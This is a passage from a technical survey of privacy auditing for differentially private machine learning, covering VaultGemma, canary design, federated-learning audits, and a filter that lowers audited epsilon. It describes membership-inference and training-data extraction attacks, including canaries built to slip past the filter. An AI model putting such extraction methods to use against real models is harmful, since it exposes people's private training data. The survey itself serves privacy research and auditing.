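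This bound holds for any differentially private procedure, but it is very loose for DP-SGD with random batches, because two copies rarely land in the same batch. A rough calculation from VaultGemma's noise and batch sizes gives an epsilon of about 6 or 7 for seven copies at the original delta, which is still a much weaker guarantee than an epsilon of 2.

Training data often contains repeated documents. In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) report that their sampling can include the same document in the training mixture up to seven times, though usually fewer than three, and that repeated sequences count as separate privacy units. They also pack text into sequences of 1,024 tokens, which can join several short documents or split a long one. A 10,000-token document fills about ten sequences, and seven copies fill about 70.

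### VaultGemma

Google trained VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model, with DP-SGD from the start instead of only during fine-tuning. The guarantee therefore covers the whole pre-training set, the same 13 trillion tokens of web pages, code and scientific articles that Google used for Gemma 2.

Training took 100,000 steps on 2,048 of Google's TPU chips, with an expected batch of 517,989 sequences and a noise multiplier of 0.614. The developers shortened the sequences to 1,024 tokens partly to make such large batches feasible. They used Poisson sampling with padding and truncation, and calculated epsilon for that sampling method. Matching the two matters a great deal with so little noise. The dataset would fill about 12.7 billion sequences, so each one enters roughly four batches. If an attacker knew which four, epsilon would be above 25 instead of 2. By the same estimate, delta is about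 one over the number of sequences, whereas the usual advice is to set it well below that.

The table compares VaultGemma's scores, in percent, with those of two models trained without differential privacy.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a passage continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
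| SIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | – |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as non-private ones from about five years earlier. VaultGemma scores well below even GPT-2 on HellaSwag. It also trails Gemma 3, but privacy doesn't explain that whole gap, since Gemma 3 has a newer architecture and training recipe.

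*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (September 2026) measures the share of factual claims in each model's writing that are correct. On AI topics, VaultGemma scored 43.2%, compared with 51.9% for Gemma 3 and 27.7% for GPT-2. On science topics, VaultGemma scored 39.5%, almost the same as GPT-2's 39.1%, while Gemma 3 scored 50.4%. Wang and colleagues had cited VaultGemma as the leading example in May, and the September paper still uses it as its private model.

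### Memorisation tests and audits

Sinha and colleagues tested VaultGemma for memorisation. They took about a million passages from the training data, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each, and checked whether it produced the next 50, either exactly or with up to 10% of the text changed. They found no memorised passages, whereas every earlier Gemma model had memorised some.

This test checks whether a model reproduces real training text, the harm that people worry about most. It also covers text that the dataset repeats many times, which a sequence-level epsilon protects least and which an audit with canaries inserted once would miss. But it doesn't give a lower bound on epsilon, and a model can reveal that a passage was in its data without reproducing it. Finding no memorised passages in a million also doesn't mean that nothing is memorised. If the passages were a representative sample,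 the true rate could still be three in a million, which would amount to tens of thousands of sequences in the training data.

The test also has no control group. A model can complete a common phrase or a standard licence without having been trained on that particular copy, and a weaker model will recite less for reasons unrelated to privacy. An audit flips a coin to decide whether each canary goes into the training data, then compares the included canaries with the excluded ones, so any difference beyond chance comes from training on them. It can detect leakage too weak to make the model recite its training data and can refute a stated epsilon, but only if the canaries are easy enough to detect.

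### Why did early canaries work badly in language models?

Developers usually tested language models with canaries made of random tokens and found little memorisation, while other researchers were extracting real training text from similar models. *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models* (Panda, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attributes this discrepancy to the choice of canaries. Random tokens often also occur in ordinary text, so training on a canary made of them leaves no distinctive trace, even if the sequence as a whole is unusual.

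Each of their canaries is a prefix followed by a single secret token. In the strongest design, the secret is a new token that appears only in the canaries. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training mainly updates the rows of tokens in the training text, so ordinary text does little to hide the canaries' effect on the new token's row. The auditor can delete or reset the extra rows afterwards. Adding them doesn't invalidate the audit, because DP-SGD's guarantee holds for any starting parameters.

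Without differential privacy, new tokens raised the true positive rate on the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B from 4.2% to 49.6%, at a false positive rate of 1%. On Llama 3.2 1B, however, random tokens reached 44.2%, compared with 28.2% for new tokens.

Panda and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-2 with DP-SGD at a provable epsilon of 4. They made 1,000 canaries, inserted half of them at random, and ran a one-run audit with 100 guesses, using only the final model's token probabilities. The table shows the average over two datasets and two fine-tuning methods.

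| Canary | How the auditor chooses the secret token | Audited epsilon (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| New token | It appears only in canaries | 0.97 |
| Bigram | It rarely follows the token before it | 0.54 |
| Unigram | It is among the rarest in the data | 0.49 |
| Model-based | The original model considers it very unlikely | 0.23 |
| Random | At random | 0.09 |

The highest lower bound on ε for new tokens was 1.24 at 95% confidence, or 1.01 at 99%. Even 100 correct guesses out of 100 would give a lower bound of only 2.99 at 99% confidence, so the number of guesses explains part of the gap to ε = 4.

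These figures depend on favourable conditions. Each canary was included in about 100 of the 1,000 training steps. The audited epsilon was zero when training was so short that the model trained on each canary about once. It was also zero when the model was trained to predict every token in the canary, as in pre-training, instead of only the secret. VaultGemma was trained on each sequence about four times and learned to predict every token, so this audit would probably give an epsilon of zero for VaultGemma even if the model leaked a lot.

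In their 2024 audit of Gemma 2, Steinke and colleagues had already used tokens that never occurred in the fine-tuning data, but they left designing better canaries to later work.

### Audits of language models in 2026

Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, want canaries that resemble real text but are still unusual, so they ask a language model to write plausible company emails at a high temperature, which makes improbable words more likely. Generating these canaries requires no access to private data, so the auditor can read them freely and insert them repeatedly to measure how leakage grows when several records share a secret.

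To test the canaries under weak privacy, they fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on emails from the energy company Enron with a noise multiplier of only 1/256. If a record enters five batches and the attacker knows which, μ is about 572, which is almost no guarantee. Yet every older type of canary gave an estimated μ below 1.35, the level at which an attack finds 75% of members at a false positive rate of 25%. Only some of the new canaries exceeded it. The estimate takes the best of many thresholds, so it tends to be too high and isn't a lower bound. Even so, the older canaries made the model look private.

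*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) varies how often a text appears in the fine-tuning data. When Gemma 3 1B was fine-tuned without differential privacy, an attacker could extract 30% of the texts that appeared once and 97% of those in the most repeated group. For Llama 3.2 1B, the figures were 0.3% and 94%. With differential privacy at an epsilon of 3, 5 or 8, the attacker extracted nothing from either model, however often a text appeared.

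The results barely changed between epsilons of 3 and 8, so they don't show how much extra protection the smaller epsilon gives. For Llama, the average exposure was 1.47 at all three levels. Ranking the true text at random among the candidates would give an average of about 1.44, so these attacks detected almost no memorization.

*Sensitivity Inflation from Cross-Record Precision Routing in Private Quantized Fine-Tuning* (2026) examines fine-tuning with low-precision numbers, where one record can affect the precision used for other records and shift the gradient sum by more than the noise allows for. The audit compared two million outputs of a single training step on the small model OPT-125M and found no violation. But the paper calculates that even a perfect attack on correctly calibrated Gaussian noise would need about 200 times more outputs for its bound to exceed the advertised epsilon.

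Other work audits models after training. *Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (Rossi, Marek and colleagues, 2026) uses random strings that already occur in training data. Examples in *Privacy Auditing for Large Language Models with Natural Identifiers* (2025) include cryptographic hashes, SSH keys (used to log in to remote computers) and shortened web addresses. The auditor can generate any number of new strings in the same format to serve as non-members. This largely avoids the confounding in audits that compare old documents with new ones, because both groups of strings are random. But the auditor still has to know which strings were in the data and how often, since the same hash may appear on many pages.

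Releasing generated text instead of the model does not stop the leakage. Meeus, Wutschitz and colleagues (2025), in *The Canary's Echo*, detected training examples using only text generated by a fine-tuned model. They also found that canaries designed for attacking a model work less well when only its generated text is available. Mitchell and colleagues strengthened the attack by fine-tuning a second model on 100,000 generated emails and testing that model for the original canaries. The second model combines traces too faint to detect in any single email. This attack was still considerably weaker than one on the original fine-tuned model.

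### Federated learning

In federated learning, a server sends the current model to a group of users' devices, each device trains it on local data, and the server combines the updates. With differential privacy, the server clips each user's update and adds noise to the sum, so the natural unit of privacy is all of one user's data.

In federated learning, participants receive intermediate models and send updates directly, so inserting a gradient canary requires no special access. But the classic audit, which requires repeated training runs, is hardly feasible. Agrawal and colleagues call repeated runs impractical because training can take days or weeks on users' own devices. The auditor may also have no data resembling what is on those devices.

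Andrew, Kairouz and colleagues (2023), in *One-shot Empirical Privacy Estimation for Federated Learning*, get around both problems with random canaries:

1. Add, say, 1,000 canary clients. Each picks a random direction and sends an update of length C in that direction whenever it takes part.
2. After training, compute the cosine of the angle between each canary's direction and the final model's parameters. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.
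3. Fit a normal distribution to these cosines.
4. Compare it with the distribution for directions that nobody used, and convert the difference to epsilon.

Step 4 needs no extra canaries because, in a model with d parameters, the cosine between a random direction and any fixed one is very nearly normal with mean 0 and variance 1/d. The two directions are almost at right angles, so the canaries barely interfere with one another or with real updates.

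If the attacker sees every model, the score is instead the largest cosine between the canary and any round's update. The formula for unused directions no longer applies, so the auditor also tracks 1,000 canaries that never take part in training.

Andrew and colleagues trained a word-prediction model with 4.1 million parameters on posts by 341,000 users of Stack Overflow, a programming forum. Training ran for 2,048 rounds, and each user took part in one. Adding the canaries lowered accuracy by at most 0.1 points. The lower bounds below are at 95% confidence, and with 1,000 canaries they cannot exceed 6.24.

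| Provable epsilon | Every model visible: estimate | Every model visible: lower bound | Final model only: estimate | Final model only: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (no noise) | 45,800 | 6.24 | 4.60 | 2.88 |
| 300 | 382 | 6.24 | 1.97 | 1.11 |
| 100 | 89.4 | 5.05 | 1.18 | 0.69 |
| 30 | 2.69 | 0.41 | 0.57 | 0.31 |

The estimate of 382 exceeds the provable epsilon of 300, which can happen because the estimate is extrapolated from a fitted curve. Andrew and colleagues stress that their estimates are not formal bounds on the worst case. The provable figures assume that the attacker knows which round the user joined. This assumption partly explains the drop from 30 to 2.69.

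The low estimates for the final model are roughly what we would expect if the other 2,047 rounds only added noise to a canary's contribution. Epsilon would then be about 2.0, 0.95 and 0.38 for the three noise levels. A real user's update points in directions that matter to the model, where later training may erase or amplify its effect, and random canaries are a poor test of this. They do show that repeated participation weakens privacy, since the estimate rose sharply when a canary took part two, four or eight times.

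The earlier method *CANIFE* (Maddock, Sablayrolles and Stock, 2022) assumes a more limited attacker, a participant who can choose their training data but can't tamper with the update. It creates a canary by adjusting an image or text until its gradient is at right angles to the updates of simulated users. The server then freezes the model and runs 100 mock rounds, with the canary in about half of them. The auditor converts the attack's success into an epsilon for one round, works out the equivalent noise level, and uses a privacy accountant to get an epsilon for the whole run.

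The measured epsilon per round was four to five times lower than the theoretical one. For a model trained on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the measured epsilon for the whole run was about 6, compared with a provable epsilon of 50. But with 100 trials, the audit can't measure more than 3.89 per round, even with a perfect attack. The privacy accountant also assumes that the server samples users independently in each round, which real federated systems can't do. Few operators would want to use up rounds on a frozen model.

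Andrew and colleagues compared CANIFE with their own method on Fashion-MNIST at a provable epsilon of 34.5. CANIFE estimated epsilon at 0.88 and their method estimated it at 6.8, while random canaries gave a direct lower bound of 1.82. CANIFE's estimate is below that bound, so it is too low for the training procedure. It might still be right for a participant who can only choose their data, because the random canaries sent updates that may be impossible to produce from real data.

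## What does a low audited epsilon show?

When a training run has a provable epsilon of 8 and an audit reports 0.3, there are three possible explanations, and the audited figure alone doesn't show which is right. The training may leak far less than the proof allows. The attack may be too weak to find the leakage. Or the audit may have used so few trials that even a perfect attack would have given a low figure.

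### Checking the attack and the number of trials

An auditor can narrow down the explanation with three checks:

1. Calculate what a perfect attack would certify at the provable epsilon, with the same number of trials and the same statistics. If this figure is low too, the audit was too small.
2. Repeat the audit with the noise switched off. Training then has no finite epsilon, so an attack that still finds little is a weak one.
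3. Give the attacker more power, such as gradient canaries and a view of every training step. If the audited epsilon climbs to the provable one, the training does leak that much, though perhaps only to an attacker who will never exist in practice.

The 2020 audit by Jagielski and colleagues fails the noise check because, on randomly initialized models, their attack detected little leakage even without noise. Its low results there are therefore weak evidence about DP-SGD. Many other audits at low epsilons are too small, including the 200-model audits by Annamalai and De Cristofaro at a provable epsilon of 1.

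The 2023 audit of final models by Nasr and colleagues, which gave an epsilon of 1.6 for CIFAR-10 at a provable epsilon of 8, passes both checks. Their attack was nearly perfect with the noise off, and by calculation, a perfect attack would typically have certified an epsilon of about 7 from the same 2,000 models. But an attack that works well without noise can do badly once noise is added, so the 1.6 may still reflect a poor attack. No audit can show that leakage is low; that takes a proof, like the ones for strongly convex losses.

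An attack can also detect a signal and still yield an audited epsilon of zero. Modi and colleagues describe an attack that flags eleven of the models trained with the canary and one of those trained without it. The ratio of 11 alone would imply an epsilon of 2.4, but the Clopper-Pearson limits reduce it to about zero. The bound stays near zero even with thousands of models per dataset if the counts are the same. Publishing the counts next to the bound would let readers see the signal.

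### A strong attack that fell to chance

*DIME* (Do and Alabi, 2026) attacks diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The best possible noise remover for a given training set uses a weighted average of the training images closest to its input. If an image was in the training set, that average lies very near it. DIME estimates the distance between the image and the average from the model's outputs. It also estimates how spread out the nearby training images are, because an image outside the training set can lie close to the average by coincidence if it is in the middle of a cluster. On CIFAR-10 models trained without differential privacy, DIME identified 50.8% of training images at a false positive rate of 1%, compared with 16.1% for the strongest earlier attack.

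Do and Alabi then trained models on 1,000 photographs from CelebA, with and without DP-SGD, and ran DIME and four older attacks on the models. The table gives true positive rates at a false positive rate of 1%, where guessing would also score 1%. The last column gives the calculated rate for a perfect attack by the strong adversary on the worst possible record, assuming a Gaussian trade-off curve.

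| Training | DIME | Best of the five attacks | Perfect attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | 22.4% | 22.4% | – |
| Epsilon 10 | 0.8% | 1.4% | 37% |
| Epsilon 4 | 1.2% | 1.4% | 8% |
| Epsilon 1 | 0.4% | 1.8% | 2% |

Do and Alabi's description of DP-SGD as "an effective, complete defense" is too strong. They acknowledge that their experiment was too small to distinguish the three privacy levels. They used half of the photographs to tune the attacks, which left 500 members for testing. At an epsilon of 1, a perfect attack would flag about 10 of them and guessing would flag 5, a difference that chance could easily hide.

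At an epsilon of 10, a perfect attack would flag about 186 of the 500 photographs, so their number doesn't explain the low result there. Either the model leaks little about ordinary photographs in this setting, or all five attacks work poorly against the noise. A model that learned little from 1,000 images under DP-SGD would also leak little about them.

The experiment uses one dataset and no canaries, so it measures the average exposure of ordinary photographs. If five of the 500 people were completely exposed, the true positive rate would rise by only about one percentage point.

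### Why averages mislead

Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) show in *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* that a defence can look private on average while leaving some people fully exposed. For example, if one defence lets an attacker identify each person with a probability of 2%, and another fully exposes one person in a hundred but protects the rest perfectly, the second looks twice as private on average.

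Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences that have no provable privacy guarantee. They found that the original evaluations underestimated leakage by about a factor of ten. Those evaluations did not measure leakage for the most vulnerable records, used weak attacks and left out any practical DP-SGD baseline. Aerni and colleagues instead inserted canaries that resemble the most vulnerable records and measured how well the attack worked on them. Ideally an auditor would attack one such record over many training runs, but using several canaries per run gives a similar answer with fewer runs.

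One of the defences they broke, HAMP, trains the model to be less confident and then replaces its confidence values with ones taken from random noise images. The predicted label stays the same, and an attacker needs only that label. A model that has memorised a mislabelled image predicts the wrong label for that image and often for shifted or mirrored copies of it. Modi and colleagues reran this attack and identified 28.5% of the mislabelled canaries at a false positive rate of 0.1%.

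The same problem affects measures computed from one finished model. *Epsilon* (Negoescu, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2023) compares the share of training records on which the model's error is below a threshold with the same share for new records, and converts the difference to an epsilon-like number. An outsider can calculate this number without retraining any model. Across more than 500 models trained on public data, it was always below the epsilon used in training. But one fully exposed record among 100,000 changes the share by only a thousandth of a percentage point, so the number could hardly have revealed such a record.

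### The dispute over large epsilons

Jayaraman and Evans (2019) observed in *Evaluating Differentially Private Machine Learning in Practice* that people often choose a large epsilon to keep the model accurate, with little understanding of how this affects privacy. At an epsilon of 8 or more, the (ε, δ) guarantee alone allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether a record was in the training data. People still train at such values, and there are reasonable arguments for doing so.

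The main reason an audited epsilon falls below the proven one is that the proof assumes an attacker who knows every other record, sees every step and can choose the gradients. Attackers who see only the final model usually do far worse, as in the diffusion experiment. Aerni and colleagues provide the best evidence that clipping and a little noise help even when the proof gives no useful guarantee. They tuned DP-SGD for accuracy, using so little noise that the provable epsilon was meaningless, and none of the five other defences could compete with it under their stronger tests.

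*SoK: Membership Inference is Harder Than Previously Thought* (2023) argues that models that perform well on new data can resist membership inference without differential privacy. This is hard to reconcile with *The Secret Sharer*, where a model leaked a planted number before it had begun to overfit.

The first argument against large epsilons is that attacks improve. In 2020, audits of the final model certified an epsilon close to zero when training started from random parameters. In 2024, audits on MNIST certified more than half of the provable epsilon, because the auditors chose starting parameters that made leakage easier to detect. Better canaries also revealed much more leakage in GPT-2. A model published today will be exposed to attacks developed later, and only the provable epsilon limits how much those attacks can reveal.

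Some people may also be far more exposed than average. Modi and colleagues audited a digit classifier in which colour marked majority and minority groups. A canary from a minority group gave an audited epsilon of 1.15, compared with 0.04 for one from a majority group.

A very large epsilon is also nearly impossible to test, because the number of trials limits how high an audit's lower bound can go. No realistic audit that uses the direct and mirror inequalities could refute a claimed epsilon of 100, so a serious coding error could go unnoticed.

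DP-SGD with a large epsilon therefore looks like a good choice for someone who would otherwise use no privacy protection or an unproven defence. But the evidence for this comes from attacks that people have already tried, and it needs updating when they find better ones, so calling that evidence a privacy guarantee would be misleading.

### Lowering the audited epsilon on purpose

Modi and colleagues designed their filter, which drops unusual training examples, to lower the audited epsilon without changing the provable one. It scores each example, usually by the largest entry of its gradient, and drops the five highest-scoring examples in every class after each pass over the data. A dropped example contributes a gradient of zero from then on. Over 100 passes, this removes 8.3% of MNIST and 10% of CIFAR-10.

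The privacy proof still holds, for two reasons, even though the filter looks at private data to decide which records to use. The first is that neighbouring datasets are still neighbours after filtering. Suppose a dataset has four records with scores of 9, 7, 4 and 2, and the target has a score of 8. Dropping the two highest scores leaves 4 and 2 without the target, and 7, 4 and 2 with it. The filtered datasets still differ in one record, but it is the record with a score of 7 instead of the target.

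The other reason is that composition doesn't require the same pair of datasets at every step. The standard proof fixes the outputs so far and bounds the privacy loss of the next step for any two neighbours. If the filter turns one pair of neighbours into another, the same bound applies, so the steps still add up to the same epsilon.

This requires each example's score to depend only on the example and the privately trained model. If scores depended on the average gradient, for instance, one record could change every score and cause the filter to drop many different records. The algorithm also must not depend on the order of the records.

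The table gives audited epsilons at a provable epsilon of 10, for an attacker who sees only the final model.

| Dataset | Canary | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Blank image | 3.71 | 0 |
| MNIST | ClipBKD | 3.46 | 0 |
| MNIST | Mislabelled image | 2.45 | 0.69 |
| CIFAR-10 | ClipBKD | 2.93 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Mislabelled image | 0.47 | 0 |

Each audit used 200 models trained with the canary and 200 trained without it. With that many models, a perfect attack would typically certify an epsilon of about 7.5, so the zeros aren't due to too few trials. The filter lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points in 24 of the 25 set-ups and by 4.6 points in the other, on Purchase-100.

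These figures use the Gaussian conversion and a threshold chosen on the same scores, both of which tend to raise the result. Choosing the threshold on a separate set of models and using the direct inequalities lowers the 3.71 to 0.18, which leaves the filter little to improve. Under the same strict method, a larger audit with 1,000 models gave 0.89 without the filter and zero with it. The improvement on MNIST therefore seems real, but it looks much smaller under the strict method.

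### Attacks designed to beat the filter

Modi and colleagues also tried to build a canary that avoids the filter. They started from a mislabelled image and repeatedly adjusted its pixels, penalising it whenever its score was high enough for the filter to drop it. The filter dropped unadjusted canaries after about 6 passes on average, while the best adjusted ones lasted about 17 out of 100. But the adjusted canary was harder to detect. Its audited epsilon was 1.96 without the filter and zero with it, compared with 2.45 and 0.65 for the original image. They tried only one approach, with 50 rounds of adjustment, so a more determined attacker might succeed.

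Gradient canaries did get past the filter. In one attack, 500 copies of a gradient canary stayed just below the score at which the filter drops examples, and the audited epsilon was 27.26 with or without the filter. That is close to the maximum an audit can report from 400 models with the Gaussian conversion, so the attack was essentially perfect. The figure is for 500 records together, so it doesn't contradict the provable epsilon of 10 for one record.

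Another attack exploited the filter by inserting 500 gradients in one direction and 600 slightly shorter ones in the opposite direction, so that their sums cancelled out. The filter dropped only the longer gradients, so the shorter ones were no longer cancelled out, and the group's audited epsilon rose from 4.43 to 27.26. Modi and colleagues failed to reproduce this with ordinary inputs instead of gradients because they could not control the lengths of the gradients throughout training.

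An attacker who can insert gradients can probably get around the filter more simply. The filter ranks examples by the largest entry of the gradient, while clipping limits the gradient's overall length. A canary of length C spread evenly over a million parameters has no entry larger than C/1,000, so the filter would hardly ever drop it. An attacker watching every step could still detect it about as well as the proof allows.

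Modi and colleagues say their results could mean that filtered training really is more private, which theorists should then try to prove, or that the attacks miss some leakage, in which case auditors need better canaries. Missed leakage is the more convincing explanation for attackers who can insert gradients, but both explanations are still possible for an attacker limited to sample canaries and the final model.

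Rare examples leak more, so a filter that removes examples based on leakage also tends to remove the data of unusual people, which average accuracy does not show. In the coloured digit data, when the minority groups made up 0.5% of the images, the filter removed all of their images and only about 1% of the majority's. When they made up 25%, it removed about 4% of the minority images.

Removing the most exposed records can also expose the next ones, which Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2022) called the privacy onion effect. Modi and colleagues checked every MNIST training image with the filter in place and found that none leaked as much as the canary had without the filter.

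Their method is useful, but once developers train models to score well on known audits, a low audited epsilon is weaker evidence that the models resist attacks nobody has tried.

### Bounds for particular attacks

Another way to make sense of a large epsilon is to calculate the best possible result for the attack that people actually fear. Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues (2024), in *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference Attacks*, do this with a formula. Suppose the attacker knows that one of two records was in the data, each with even odds. The attacker's chance of guessing which is at most about

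½ + ½ · erf( q√T / (√2 · σ) ),

where erf is the error function, a standard function related to the normal distribution. For the earlier MNIST example (q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps), this gives 60%. The corresponding epsilon, for replacing a record, is 2.0, and on its own that would allow 88%. A trainer can also use the formula in reverse. To keep the attacker below 51% over 5,000 steps, the sampling rate must be at most about 0.00035 times the noise multiplier.

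The formula is an approximation, like the central limit formula for epsilon. At a sampling rate of 0.001, its estimate of the attacker's advantage (twice the amount by which the success rate exceeds 50%) was within 0.01 of a numerical accountant's for noise multipliers of 1 or more and up to 50 passes. Cherubin and colleagues advise against using it when the noise multiplier is below 1. The formula also limits average accuracy, which is less informative about confident attacks. In one of their examples, it limits the true positive rate to 3.8% at a false positive rate of 1%, while the full trade-off function limits it to 1.2%.

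They also consider attribute inference, in which the attacker knows most of a record and wants to fill in a sensitive field. For example, it is no secret that a person took part in a census, but their answers may be private. The bound on the attacker's success depends on how far the clipped gradient moves when only that field changes. If it never moved by more than 0.2C in the MNIST example, instead of the 2C that replacing a whole record allows, the attacker's chance of guessing correctly between two values would be at most about 51%.

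That movement is not guaranteed to be small, so the trainer has to measure it by computing gradients for every possible value of the field. The resulting bound depends on the private data, so publishing it could reveal who was in the dataset.

A similar argument applies to reconstruction, in which the attacker tries to recover the secret itself. Suppose one record contains a random PIN with k possible values, and the attacker makes one guess. If the record was not in the training data, the guess is right with probability 1/k. This probability is a false positive rate, so the direct inequality limits the chance of a correct guess when the record is present to e^ε/k + δ. The table gives the limits for an epsilon of 8 and for the Gaussian curve with μ = 1.57 that fitted De and colleagues' CIFAR-10 run.

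| Length of PIN | Blind guess | Limit from epsilon 8 alone | Limit from μ = 1.57 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 digits | 0.01% | 30% | 1.6% |
| 6 digits | 0.0001% | 0.3% | 0.07% |

An epsilon of 8 can therefore give real protection against recovering a long secret even though it gives little against membership inference. The protection shrinks if the secret appears in several records, or if the attacker has already narrowed it down to a few candidates. Hayes and colleagues derived general bounds on reconstruction, and Annamalai and colleagues note in their 2025 survey that auditors can use these too. To do so, the auditor draws each canary at random from a short list, then runs an attack to identify which one was used in training.

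Unlike an audit, these bounds cover every attack of the stated kind. Their proofs assume that the attacker sees every intermediate model. Cherubin and colleagues report that they tried and failed to find smaller bounds for an attacker who sees only the final model.

### What should an audit report state?

In their survey, Annamalai and colleagues found that papers often scatter the details of an audit or leave them out. Several papers, including Annamalai and De Cristofaro's 2024 audit, don't state which neighbouring relation they use. Others report no confidence interval, or search over many thresholds and then report an interval that is valid only for a single threshold.

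They propose including an "auditing card" in the paper's appendix or the code repository, listing the privacy guarantee under audit, the neighbouring relation, the sampling scheme, the attacker's powers and the confidence interval. Like Gomez and colleagues, they recommend reporting μ directly when the guarantee is Gaussian DP.

Two more entries would help readers interpret a low result: the number of trials, with the figure a perfect attack would reach, and the result of the same attack with the noise off. Here is most of such a card for the unfiltered MNIST audit by Modi and colleagues:

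| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
| Guarantee | Gaussian DP, converted to epsilon at δ = 10⁻⁵ |
| Neighbouring relation | Add or remove one record |
| Sampling | Poisson |
| Attacker | Sees the final model, inserts one blank image |
| Confidence | Clopper-Pearson limits, with no correction for choosing the threshold on the same scores |
| Trials | 200 models with the canary, 200 without |
| Provable epsilon | 10 |
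| Perfect attack with these trials | About 7.5 |
| Audited epsilon | 3.71 |
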